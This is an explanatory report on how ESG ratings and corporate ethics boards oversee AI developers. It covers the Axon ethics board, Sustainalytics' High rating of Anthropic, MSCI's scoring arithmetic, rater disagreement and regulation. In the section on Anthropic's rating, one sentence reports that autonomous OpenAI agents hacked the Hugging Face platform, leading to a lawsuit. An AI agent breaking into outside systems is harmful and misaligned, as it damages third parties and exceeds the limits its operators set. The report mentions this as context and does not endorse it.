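# Effectiveness of ESG ratings and corporate ethics boards in overseeing AI developers

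## ESG ratings, ethics boards and what it takes to oversee a company

AI developers, the companies that train and release artificial intelligence (AI) models, face two kinds of private oversight alongside the law. Rating firms grade a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks or conduct and sell the grades to investors. Ethics boards, safety committees and trusts, which are either part of the company or tied to it by contract, advise it on what to build and release, and in a few cases can block it from doing so. People disagree about how much either kind of oversight restrains developers, and most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

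The rating firm Morningstar Sustainalytics put Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in its High category for ESG risk shortly before the company went public in November 2026. High is the second worst of five categories. Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics*, attributes the rating mainly to harm that the company's products might do, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics. Lupu credits Anthropic with several safeguards, including a published policy on severe risks and a safety committee of its directors, but faults it for disclosing little about how it handles conflicts of interest. Sustainalytics cannot give Anthropic instructions, so any influence the rating has on the company depends on how investors use it.

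An ethics board works closer to the product. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set one up in 2018. By 2019 it had eleven outside members from computer science, policing, privacy and civil liberties, and it mainly considered whether police cameras should recognise faces. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that the technology was too unreliable to justify using on body cameras, and that it performed worse on women, young people and people of colour. The board asked Axon not to develop products that match a face against a database. Axon agreed, "given the current state of the technology", according to *Axon AI Ethics Board*, a page by the Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board. Axon does not train large general-purpose models, but its board described its own workings in unusual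 detail.

### Who runs a company, and where the overseers attach

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors, which has legal authority over it. Directors set strategic priorities, oversee risk and can replace senior executives, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). Many directors work part-time, though, and know mostly what management tells them. The executives, led by a chief executive, run the company from day to day and usually decide when a product is ready. Staff build and test the product and are often the first to know when something is wrong with it.

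ESG ratings work through shareholders. A poor rating can give them a reason to sell, question management or vote against a director, so its effect depends on how much power they have. Owning shares does not always bring much power. Hawthorne (2026) explains in *Anthropic* that the company's five classes of shares largely separate a claim on the profits from a say in how the company is run.

An ethics board is a standing group that a company appoints to advise on, or decide, ethical questions about its products. It usually has none of the legal powers of a board of directors. Most ethics boards are attached to the company's executives. Axon's chief executive and head of machine learning regularly attended its ethics board's meetings, and the board's stated purpose was to guide and advise, "not to formally approve particular products". Employees could also take concerns to a designated board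 member.

Safety committees and trusts work through a company's directors, either by sitting among them or by choosing them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the two main examples. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation controls the business, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Both businesses are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This legal form does not determine who decides whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes ordinary release decisions. Stokel-Walker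 found that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale leaves unclear who makes them there.

### What ESG means, and how ethics bodies began

ESG is an investors' term that came into use in 2004, in a report that a group of financial institutions wrote at the invitation of the United Nations. Tayan's *ESG Ratings* reports that investors and corporate boards still rarely used the term in the early 2010s. Demand then grew very fast, and in one survey that Tayan cites, 88 percent of investment professionals used ratings from outside firms. The term has two meanings, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Most individual investors probably take it to mean the effect a company has on workers, customers, neighbours and the environment. Most rating firms measure how social and environmental problems could affect the company's finances, a test known as financial materiality. Sustainalytics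 combines a company's exposure to such risks with its management of them, and its *Information Center for Issuers* (2025) defines the resulting categories by the risk to the value of the enterprise. The chief executive of MSCI, another large rating firm, conceded to Bloomberg Businessweek that ordinary investors "for sure don't understand" this.

This difference matters a great deal for AI. A model that helped somebody cause a disaster would lower its developer's rating through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but harm that cost the company nothing would barely affect the rating. Investors also seem to have lost some interest in ESG. Fortune (2026) found that AI companies said little about their effect on the climate as they prepared to sell shares, and took this as a sign of a "post-ESG" Wall Street. The companies will still have to report their emissions under a California law that began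 to take effect in November 2026.

Ethics bodies at AI companies go back at least to 2014, when Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind and, according to press reports at the time, agreed to create an ethics board as part of the deal. More followed towards the end of the decade, as AI products reached policing, hiring and public debate before any laws had been written for them. Axon's board said it existed because legislatures and courts react slowly, so companies must govern themselves to some degree but lack the expertise to do it alone. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues listed a committee advising Microsoft's leadership, a review committee inside DeepMind, and a Meta board with binding power over content decisions. But these bodies met suspicion early on. Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* that Axon's board faced a backlash involving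 more than 40 groups before it had met. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join. The general complaint is ethics washing, the charge that a company uses ethics bodies or statements to look responsible without changing its conduct.

### Accountability, and four questions to ask of an overseer

Testing that charge requires an account of what real oversight would involve. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, offers a widely used one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a board of directors. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, another paper by Bovens, separates this arrangement from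 accountability as a virtue, which is what people mean when they praise an organisation for being open and responsible. A developer could have that virtue without having to answer to any forum.

Applied to AI developers, the definition leads to four questions:

1. Does the overseer get the information it needs?
2. Can it stop or change a decision?
3. Is it independent of the people it judges?
4. Does anything follow when the company ignores it?

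An overseer's need for information follows directly from Bovens's obligation to explain. Rating firms rely largely on what companies publish, supplemented by press reports, government data and questionnaires, so where Anthropic discloses little, an analyst can do little more than note the gap. Axon's board had better access, since its members put written questions to engineers and, by their own account, always got an answer. Even so, they once learned of a product under development only shortly before the meeting to discuss it, and they came to think that advice was most useful before design began, when changes were still easy to make.

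The power to stop a decision goes somewhat beyond Bovens's account of accountability. Accountability "basically takes place ex post", after the event, according to the book chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*. That is good enough for many corporate decisions, because a company can withdraw a bad product and pay damages. It works less well for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. An overseer that can only comment after the release cannot prevent it, though it may still influence the next one.

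How a board's members are appointed and paid is better evidence of its independence than the label "external". Axon chose the first members of its ethics board. It paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per full meeting, or $15,000 a year for two meetings. Those sums are unlikely to sway a senior academic, and some members declined the money or gave it away. Control over appointments is a more serious concern, and it also arises at the AI developers. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees of the trust. At OpenAI, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

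Independence can also limit an overseer's access to information, and an overseer with no ties to a company may have very little to examine. Axon's board members got candid answers partly because they had signed confidentiality agreements, but those agreements were one reason some civil rights advocates stayed away.

In 2022 Axon announced plans for a Taser-equipped drone for use in schools without consulting its ethics board. Most of the members resigned, which was about the only sanction they had. Formal authority can also fail if the employees and investors a company depends on oppose its use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within four days after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

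### Why effect is hard to prove

An oversight body can be judged on three things: whether it exists, whether it is active, and whether it changes what the company does. A charter or a list of members is enough to show that it exists. Showing that it is active takes a little more evidence. Axon's board met three times in its first year or so and published a long report, and DeepMind's review committee, by the company's account, met every two weeks. A body has an effect only if the company acts differently because of it. Much praise of corporate safeguards rests on existence alone. Lupu is careful on this point, writing that Anthropic's measures suggest a formal framework for managing risk, but that investors also need evidence of controls "working as intended".

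An overseer's effect is hard to judge mainly because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. In 2018 Axon was considering adding face recognition to its cameras, and a year later it publicly declined on its ethics board's advice, but it might have declined anyway. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and the batteries of the day could not have powered continuous scanning through an officer's shift. According to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, a backlash from civil liberties advocates also helped persuade Axon and the largest technology companies to pause sales of face recognition to police. Motorola Solutions, a competitor outside the board's oversight, kept the feature off its cameras too, citing its own ethical principles.

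The pause ended in December 2025, when police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon cameras against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon's chief executive said the technology had become much more accurate, which fits the condition attached to the original promise. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, wanted to see the evidence and objected that the trial was going ahead without enough public debate or outside testing. The board probably helped delay a product by about six years, but nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say how much of the delay was due to the board.

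Confidentiality hides some of the best evidence that ethics boards can work. Under their agreements with Axon, members of its board could discuss a technology once it became public, but not one that never reached production. If they talked the company out of a bad idea altogether, the public would not hear of it. In their report, the members claim only that their deliberations appear to have caused Axon "to shift directions", and they give few details. The press does report when a board collapses. Google's outside advisory council on AI is well known chiefly because the company closed it a week after announcing it. People who rely on press coverage will therefore tend to underrate ethics boards.

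Companies' own success stories err in the other direction, though some contain usable evidence. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's decision to publish AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The company had considered leaving out the predictions in which the system had low confidence. Biologists and other specialists among the more than 30 outside experts it consulted persuaded it to include them with clear labels, and the review committee then endorsed the release plan. This account is useful because it records what DeepMind had considered doing earlier, which readers can compare with the outcome. But DeepMind is reporting on itself, it gave up little by making the change, and the specialists seem to deserve more of the credit than the committee.

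Statistical comparisons can partly overcome this problem when there are enough companies. By Tayan's count, MSCI rated 8,500 companies and Sustainalytics more than 13,000, so researchers can compare firms whose ratings changed with similar firms whose ratings did not. Hardly any of those firms train frontier AI models, so results for banks and carmakers apply to AI developers only by analogy. There is even less evidence on ethics boards. Schuett and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023 and found several case studies, but wrote that the topic "remains understudied".

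## How an ESG rating is calculated and why raters disagree

MSCI gives each company one of seven grades, from AAA down to CCC, based on how it compares with others in its industry. A software firm and a coal miner can therefore both get an A without running equal risks or doing equal harm. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) explains the arithmetic in enough detail that a reader can work through most of it by hand. In March 2026, MSCI introduced a new version of the model that changed many inputs but kept the same basic sequence of steps.

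### Choosing the issues that count

MSCI works from a list of 33 key issues, such as carbon emissions, labour management, and privacy and data security. Six concern governance and apply to every company. From the other 27, which are environmental and social, MSCI picks between two and seven for each industry by estimating how much harm each line of business does to other people or the environment. Underground coal mines, for example, average 0.45 deaths per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.13 for surface mines, so MSCI scores them as more exposed on health and safety. MSCI typically proposes adding an issue when an industry ranks in the top fifth on it and has an average exposure of at least 5 out of 10.

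None of the 33 issues is specific to AI, and the closest are product safety and quality, and privacy and data security. Analysts can add an issue for an individual company that has an unusual business model or faces a severe controversy over an issue not on its industry's usual list. About 21 percent of companies had such an addition in March 2024.

In MSCI's ratings, each environmental or social issue usually counts for 5 to 30 percent of the total, and governance for at least 33 percent. An issue gets more weight when the industry contributes heavily to the harm and when the risk is likely to reach companies soon. A high-impact issue expected within two years weighs three times as much as a low-impact issue five or more years away. According to MSCI's *ESG Industry Materiality Map*, the firm resets the weights every year. The timing rule gives less weight to slow or distant dangers, which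 is a drawback for AI because some of the worst harms people worry about have not happened yet.

### A worked example

MSCI gives a company two scores out of 10 on each environmental or social issue. Exposure reflects how much risk comes with the company's businesses and locations, and a high score is bad. Management reflects its policies, programmes and track record, and a high score is good. For risks, MSCI combines them like this:

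key issue score = 7 − (exposure − management)

Exposure below 2 counts as 2, and the result cannot go below 0 or above 10. A more exposed company needs better management to reach the same score. A company with the maximum exposure of 10 scores only 7 even with perfect management, while a company with an exposure of 2 or less scores 5 even if it does nothing about the risk.

In a February 2026 presentation, MSCI (2026) illustrated the method by scoring how an American consumer electronics company handles privacy and data security. The company got full marks on eight of ten indicators and half marks on the other two, which covered its data protection programmes for suppliers and its measures to address data breaches. The numbers are illustrative but fit the formula.

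| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | weighted average of ten indicators | 9.0 |
| Controversies | deduction | −1.3 |
| Management | 9.0 − 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Exposure | from the company's businesses and locations | 8.5 |
| Key issue score | 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) | 6.2 |

Without the controversies, the company would have scored 7.5. All ten indicators in this example describe internal arrangements, such as policies, certificates, staff training and audits. None measures how often the company lost its customers' data, so incidents affect the score only through the deduction for controversies.

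Under the 2024 method, the deduction depends on how serious and widespread the harm was, and on whether MSCI's analysts consider the case "structural", meaning that it points to weaknesses that could cost the company money later. MSCI deducts 5 points for a very severe case if it is structural and 3 if it is not. Two incidents that do the same damage to the public can therefore affect a rating quite differently.

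MSCI also has rules for missing information. If a company does not publish its injury rates, for example, MSCI gives it 3 out of 10 on that indicator, which is below average but not the worst score. A company with terrible figures may therefore score higher by not publishing them. MSCI is stricter on governance, where it assumes that an undisclosed policy does not exist. Exposure, which makes up half of the environmental and social contribution to the rating, depends much less on voluntary disclosure because MSCI can usually work it out from ordinary financial reports.

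### From a score to a letter

MSCI next takes a weighted average of the key issue scores and a governance score, which starts at 10 and loses points for each weakness. It then rescales the average against a low and a high benchmark for the industry. A company at or below the low benchmark gets 0, and one at or above the high benchmark gets 10. If the benchmarks were 3 and 7, a company with an average of 6 would get 7.5, which is an AA. If its peers were better and the benchmarks were 4 and 8, the same average would become 5.0, which is a BBB, two ratings lower.

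The seven letter ratings divide the 10-point scale into equal bands, each about 1.43 points wide, and AAA begins at about 8.57. The 2026 model adds a buffer of 0.1 points on either side of each threshold. A company rated AAA keeps that rating until its score falls below 8.471, while a company rated AA must score above about 8.67 to move up. Two companies that both score 8.5 can therefore have different ratings, depending on their previous ones. MSCI (2026) also requires an AAA company to meet a minimum standard of corporate governance and have no direct involvement in an ongoing controversy of the worst kind.

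### What a change of grade means

MSCI's new model, version 5.0, took effect on 23 March 2026. According to MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026), the deduction for a controversy now also depends on the company's role in it and whether it is ongoing. MSCI (2025) had announced that indirect and concluded controversies would count for less. That makes some sense for a measure of future risk, but it also lets a rating recover from a past harm as the case closes, even if the victims are no better off.

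Ratings can also change faster than they used to. *Can US equity funds time ESG* (2026) describes how MSCI previously updated the underlying data continuously but released final scores only once a year. MSCI now recalculates scores every week, and a large enough change can prompt a review of a company's letter rating. Otherwise, MSCI reviews the rating within 12 months of the last review.

Before the launch, MSCI simulated the effect on the companies it rates and found that about 37 percent would change rating, almost all by a single letter, with upgrades and downgrades nearly balanced. Roughly 26 of those 37 percentage points came from the new model and 11 from new data, so about 70 percent of the changes were unrelated to anything the companies had done. The other 30 percent need not reflect better or worse conduct either, since new data can also mean that a company has started publishing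 something it was already doing.

This was an unusual year, but changes in method have altered ratings before. Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* describes MSCI's switch to industry-specific indicators after it bought a competitor in 2010, which raised some ratings and lowered others without any change in the companies. *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance* (Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon, 2022) studied a similar recalibration at Sustainalytics and found that share prices reacted anyway. MSCI also resets its industry benchmarks from time to time, as it did for software and services in March 2025, which can change a company's letter rating even if its own average score stays the same. MIT Sloan (2022) reported on research that found "widespread and repeated" changes to a leading data vendor's historical scores.

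A new grade is therefore weak evidence of a change in conduct unless the individual scores show what changed. MSCI gives its clients those scores, and the 2026 update added several hundred more.

An unchanged grade can also mislead, because the rater may have adjusted the score to keep it. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes a working paper by Florian Berg and three co-authors on MSCI's ratings from 2014 to 2022. The researchers compared the score MSCI gave each company with the score it would have received under MSCI's published rules. MSCI's scores clustered just short of the thresholds for a new letter grade, while the reconstructed scores did not. They concluded that MSCI's review committees often adjusted scores to avoid changing a grade, perhaps because changes force investors into costly trades.

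MSCI (2026) rejected these claims in a blog post, saying that the researchers could not fully reproduce its scoring and had ignored a change of method in 2020. This is a serious objection because the whole finding depends on their reconstruction of the scores. MSCI also said that its current scores show no bunching, but that is weak evidence about the years up to 2022. The MIT release treats a letter change in 24.3 percent of reviewed cases as strikingly low, but MSCI argues that a rate of at least 25 percent a year is too high for systematic suppression. Neither figure means much unless we know how many letters should have changed. MSCI says that clients can see the scores from before any committee adjustment, so someone with access could probably settle the question.

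### Sustainalytics and the risk left over

Sustainalytics, which put Anthropic in its High category, measures how much risk remains after a company has done what it can to manage it:

unmanaged risk = exposure − managed risk

Lower Sustainalytics scores are better. A score below 10 is Negligible, 10 to 20 is Low, 20 to 30 is Medium, 30 to 40 is High, and 40 or more is Severe. A company with 50 points of exposure that manages 18 of them would score 32, which is High. Sustainalytics does not rescale this result against industry peers as MSCI does, so a company in a risky industry can get a bad rating even if it is the best in that industry.

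Sustainalytics starts with a standard exposure score for the company's type of business, then adjusts it for the individual company using factors it calls betas. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating* (2024) shows how much these settings depend on judgement. Until June 2024, every company had an exposure score of 9.0 for corporate governance. Sustainalytics then cut the starting score to 7 for many industries, including internet software, and added a beta for the largest shareholder's share of the votes. That beta could matter for AI companies whose founders control most of the votes.

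Sustainalytics also adjusts its ratings for incidents, such as accidents or lawsuits, which it sorts into numbered categories by severity. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating Methodology Update* (2025) announced that from September 2025 incidents in the two mildest categories would no longer affect the score, although investors would still see them in the company's report. Sustainalytics previously considered both an incident's effect on the world and the risk it posed to the company, but now considers only the possible effect on the company's value.

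### What financial materiality leaves out

MSCI and Sustainalytics have moved further towards financial materiality with these changes. Clarity AI's *ESG Rating Methodology* (2026) takes the same financial approach. Some other raters, including S&P Global and ISS, also consider a company's effect on people and the environment in at least some of their products. Investors call this double materiality.

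MSCI considers harm to outsiders when it decides which issues an industry faces and how severe a controversy is, but its final rating is about the company's finances. There is a reasonable case for this focus, since investors need to know what they stand to lose, and a rating with one clear purpose is easier to use than a vague judgement of virtue.

The approach still misses harm that costs the company nothing. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, give the example of child labour in an industry where it has no material effect on profits.

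Financial risk ratings also poorly reflect the severity of the largest AI accidents. Shareholders normally cannot lose more than their investment, so once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a developer, further damage costs them nothing. A disaster that did ten times as much harm as the company could pay for would therefore look about as bad in a financial risk rating as one that did a thousand times as much, even though the second would be far worse for the people harmed.

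### Why raters disagree

ESG raters often reach different conclusions about the same company, even when they say they measure much the same thing. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) compared six raters: MSCI, Sustainalytics, KLD, Moody's, S&P Global and Refinitiv. In the final version of the paper, the correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means the scores move together perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, agree closely.

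The researchers sorted each rater's indicators into a common set of categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement, 56 percent.** Raters judge the same topic using different indicators. One might assess privacy by a company's policies and another by its data breaches.
- **Scope, 38 percent.** Raters cover different topics. One might count lobbying, for example, while another leaves it out.
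- **Weight, 6 percent.** Raters agree on the topics but disagree about their importance.

Investors can't remove much of the disagreement by choosing their own weights, because differences in weight account for only a small share of it. Most of it is already in the scores for individual topics.

Part of the measurement problem is that a rater's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives on specific topics, which the researchers call a rater effect. If an analyst already thinks well of a company, a good score for data security may partly reflect that impression, so the separate scores in a report are not fully independent evidence.

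### Whether noisy ratings still carry information

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon do not think investors should discard the ratings. In their 2023 article with Jason Jay, they treat each score as a mixture of a company's true ESG performance and noise, and estimate that noise makes up more than 60 percent of it. To reduce the noise, they predicted a given rater's scores from those of up to seven other raters, which keeps what the raters have in common and removes much of what is peculiar to one of them. The relationship with stock returns was more than twice as strong for the predicted scores as for the raw scores, and it became statistically significant.

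This is decent evidence that ratings contain information of interest to investors, but weaker evidence that they track good conduct. Raters may share mistakes as well as insights, particularly when they read the same company reports, and the method cannot easily separate the two. A link with stock returns also does not show that better-rated companies do less harm.

Berg and colleagues also oppose making all raters use one formula, because people disagree about whether climate change, discrimination or poverty matters most, and no single set of weights can reflect all of their preferences. They also point out that averaging lets a company offset worse treatment of one group with better treatment of another. Suppose a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, for an average of 40. It could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people slightly better and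 still average 40, which most people would find unacceptable. An AI developer could similarly offset weak product safety with better scores elsewhere. Berg and colleagues would prefer regulators to standardise what companies disclose and make raters explain their methods, so that raters disagree only about how to interpret the facts.

Better disclosure would help, because raters fill many gaps with estimates. Even for carbon emissions, which have an agreed unit and established accounting rules, Trucost, a data provider owned by S&P Global, estimated about 80 percent of its figures for companies' direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy. Tests of AI models for dangerous abilities are much harder to compare across companies.

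### Who pays the raters, and what the rules require

Investors generally pay for ESG ratings, whereas companies usually pay for their own credit ratings, so ESG raters lack an obvious incentive to flatter the companies they rate. In *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products*, Pfaff and Utermarck (2026) surveyed investors who together manage about $28 trillion and found that they used six providers on average. A company therefore cannot easily escape a bad rating by pleasing one provider. Most of the investors also produced their own ratings.

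Conflicts of interest remain. MSCI acknowledges that companies it rates may buy other products from the group, and that it earns fees based on the assets in investments linked to its indexes, though it says it has taken steps to protect the independence of its ratings. Ballotpedia's *Study argues ESG raters could have conflicts of interest* (2023) quotes research concluding that the business of building indexes influences ratings. MSCI also offers provisional ratings to private companies that request them, using both public sources and confidential information from the company. A private AI developer could therefore obtain a rating, but the public could not check all the information behind it.

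Regulators have focused on these conflicts and on the secrecy of raters' methods. The European Union adopted a regulation on ESG ratings in 2024. It entered into force in January 2025, and its main requirements are due to apply from July 2026. Rating firms based in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, and foreign firms need one of several forms of recognition. Raters must disclose their methods, data sources and assumptions, how they weight the environmental, social and governance parts, and any use of AI in producing the rating. They must also state whether a rating covers financial risk, effects on the world, or both.

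The United Kingdom is introducing similar rules more slowly. The government published draft legislation in November 2024, and the Financial Conduct Authority consulted on detailed rules in December 2025. Firms that sell ratings into the British market would need the authority's permission. As of March 2026, the regime was still under development, and many raters had signed a voluntary code of conduct.

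The EU regulation does not regulate the content of ratings and is explicitly not intended to make raters use the same method. Under it, a rater can give no weight to the harm an AI company does to the public, as long as it discloses what its rating measures. India went further and required raters to consider ESG issues specific to the Indian market. Several global firms afterwards withdrew or restructured their services there.

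## What ESG ratings and AI safety scorecards say about AI developers

Anthropic is a useful test case for ESG ratings because its whole business is frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. At Microsoft or Amazon, the risks of AI are mixed with those of everything else the company sells. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Lupu explained Sustainalytics' High risk rating of the company. *Anthropic labeled 'high risk' as investors' concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) described researchers and investors raising concerns about the company's ESG risks in the same week.

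### Why Sustainalytics rated Anthropic High

Sustainalytics treats its categories as comparable across sectors, so in principle an AI developer rated High carries about as much unmanaged financial risk as an oil company rated High.

Lupu thinks business ethics, which here mostly means conflicts of interest in how Anthropic obtains computing power, could eventually outweigh every other ESG issue for the company. Anthropic has committed to buy $819 billion of computing power, and Morningstar estimates that nearly $500 billion of that involves suppliers with AI ambitions of their own, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Some of Anthropic's competitors are also its investors. A supplier that is both might keep scarce chips for its own models, or use its influence as a shareholder to get better terms as a seller.

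The commitments are very large for a firm of Anthropic's size. *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so the commitments equal about 25 years of sales at that rate. But Anthropic only launched its first commercial product in 2023, so its current revenue is a poor guide to what it will be able to pay.

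Product governance, another driver of the rating, concerns the harm a company's products might do. Lupu mentions harmful, biased and misleading outputs, misuse, and the growing autonomy of AI systems, and credits Anthropic with three safeguards. One is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. The others are the board's Safety and Risk Committee and certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. None of these safeguards shows whether a particular model was safe to release, or whether the committee has ever delayed one.

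In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into possible dangers of Claude. California has sued OpenAI because the company's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic discloses a good deal about safety, privacy and cybersecurity. Lupu found less about how it handles conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance, and the company publishes no comprehensive ESG report. Sustainalytics can only credit management it can see, so a risky line of business and thin disclosure both raise the risk score. The risk category alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic might improve its rating by publishing conflict-of-interest rules it already has, without changing its practices.

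### Risk to investors and danger to other people

Under the definition in Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024), a High rating means that Anthropic's investors could lose a lot of money. The rating is only indirect evidence that the company's models could hurt people.

The same facts can matter in both ways. Lupu treats Anthropic's ties with its suppliers as a conflict of interest that should worry shareholders. Caldecott worries that these ties could spread losses through the financial system to people who aren't shareholders.

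In other cases, the interests of investors and the public may conflict. In 2026 a US government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, then its flagship model, worldwide within days of launch. Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) treats the episode as a lesson in regulatory risk and examines the swing in Anthropic's valuation that followed. The withdrawal itself harmed shareholders, but it protected everyone else if the government was right to worry about the model.

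That report compares Anthropic and OpenAI on six dimensions, including risk and safety, accountability and transparency, so it is more specific to AI than the rating. But it is also written for investors, to help them spot governance and regulatory risks before these affect revenue or profit margins.

Neither MSCI nor Sustainalytics appears to have a separate score for model testing or release decisions. MSCI has no key issue specific to AI, and Sustainalytics considers safety frameworks as one part of product governance. An investor would need another source to find out whether a developer tests its models properly.

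### How the large technology companies score

Most of the big listed companies that build or supply AI have lower, and therefore better, scores than Anthropic. Sustainalytics' *Alphabet, Inc* gives scores for Alphabet, Meta and two Chinese developers, Tencent and Alibaba. Sustainalytics' *Microsoft Corp* and *NVIDIA Corp* cover the two companies with the lowest risk, and Amazon's score comes from a guide by the broker Saxo.

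| Company | Score | Category | Exposure | Management | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 12.5 | Low | Low | Strong | about early 2025 |
| Microsoft | 14.2 | Low | Low | Strong | about early 2025 |
| Tencent | 18.6 | Low | – | – | about early 2025 |
| Alibaba | 20.1 | Medium | – | – | about early 2025 |
| Alphabet | 23.9 | Medium | Medium | Average | about early 2025 |
| Amazon | 30 | High | – | – | 2024 |
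| Meta | 32.7 | High | – | – | about early 2025 |
| Anthropic | 30 to 40 | High | – | – | November 2026 |

Most of these scores are well over a year old, and they predate Sustainalytics' decision to stop counting the mildest incidents, so small differences between companies mean little.

Nvidia ranked fifth of 370 semiconductor companies. AI developers train many of their models on its chips, but if a model does harm, the developer is much more likely than the chipmaker to be sued. A financial risk rating measures the losses a company itself might have to pay for, so a supplier can be rated very safe even when its customers are not.

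Alphabet makes just under 90 percent of its revenue from Google services, mostly advertising. Its rating therefore covers much more than the models built by Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. If Google DeepMind were a separate company, Sustainalytics might well rate it closer to Anthropic.

Older problems, mostly unrelated to the safety of AI models, seem to explain the worst scores. Meta came 1,093rd of 1,098 software companies. Sustainalytics' *Expanding ESG Transparency in Private Markets* (June 2026) links a serious controversy at Meta to investigations and lawsuits over harm to users of its platforms. It also connects Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft with persistent antitrust cases, and Amazon with significant labour disputes. Meta's High rating is therefore probably not a judgement on its AI.

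The public cannot easily check this because Sustainalytics blurs the list of issues behind Microsoft's score on its free page, along with the controversies that affected it. The page does show the total score, the company's rank, and one-word ratings for its exposure to ESG risk and its management of that risk.

Analysts have assessed AI under general ESG categories for some years. Morningstar's *Beware of the ESG Risks in These 8 AI Companies*, which used data from October 2023, picked four of Sustainalytics' existing issues as the most relevant to AI: business ethics, carbon from a company's own operations, data privacy and security, and product governance. Microsoft came out well, while Amazon and Meta carried more risk. According to the article, AI was then a very small part of these companies' revenue. Three of the four issues also drove Anthropic's rating three years later, even though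 Anthropic's entire business is AI.

Other raters have scored the big companies higher. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Magnificent 7* (2024) used measures from the rating firm ISS to compare seven of the largest American technology companies with the rest of a 500-company index. The seven scored very well on ESG overall but lagged on alignment with the United Nations' development goals. Microsoft advertises an AAA from MSCI for 2023 and a thirteenth consecutive year in a Dow Jones sustainability index that relies on an assessment by S&P Global. Such grades go out of date quickly, since 25 to 37 percent of the companies MSCI rates change grade in a typical year, according to its *ESG Ratings model update*.

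AI may be changing the environmental part of these ratings faster than the rest. ISS's measures put the seven companies well ahead on carbon in 2024. By October 2026, *The ESG Risks Clouding the Magnificent Seven's AI Boom* (Richter, 2026) warned that AI infrastructure was moving the companies away from their climate targets, and that the accounting for purchased energy could obscure the growing risk. A company can report lower emissions by buying certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere, even if its data centre draws on a local grid that burns gas. Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality* predicts that technology companies will keep relying on such certificates.

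### Developers that are not listed on a stock exchange

Developers can become very large before they go public and have to meet the disclosure requirements for listed companies. In 2026 Sustainalytics began to track controversies, such as lawsuits and accidents, at about 30 large private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the AI search company Perplexity. It rates each controversy from 1 (mildest) to 5, based on its effect on the world and the financial risk to the company.

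In May 2026, none of these companies had a controversy above Category 2, although OpenAI already had dozens of recorded incidents. OpenAI accounted for over 70 percent of the intellectual property controversies, followed by Perplexity and Anthropic, mainly because authors and journalists had sued over the use of their work. OpenAI was also the only company with controversies about the social impact of its products, which concerned allegations that misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to harmful incidents.

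The low categories for financial risk partly reflect how Sustainalytics calculates them. For a private company, it compares the likely cost of an incident with the company's market valuation, so the same incident counts for less when investors value the developer more highly. In April 2026 it used a valuation of about $842 billion for OpenAI and $12 billion for Mistral. A $1 billion settlement would equal about 0.1 percent of OpenAI's valuation and about 8 percent of Mistral's.

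Sustainalytics valued Anthropic at about $465 billion in early April, and according to Caldecott a funding round in May valued it at $965 billion. Any given legal bill therefore shrank by about half as a share of the company's value, even though the harm behind it was the same.

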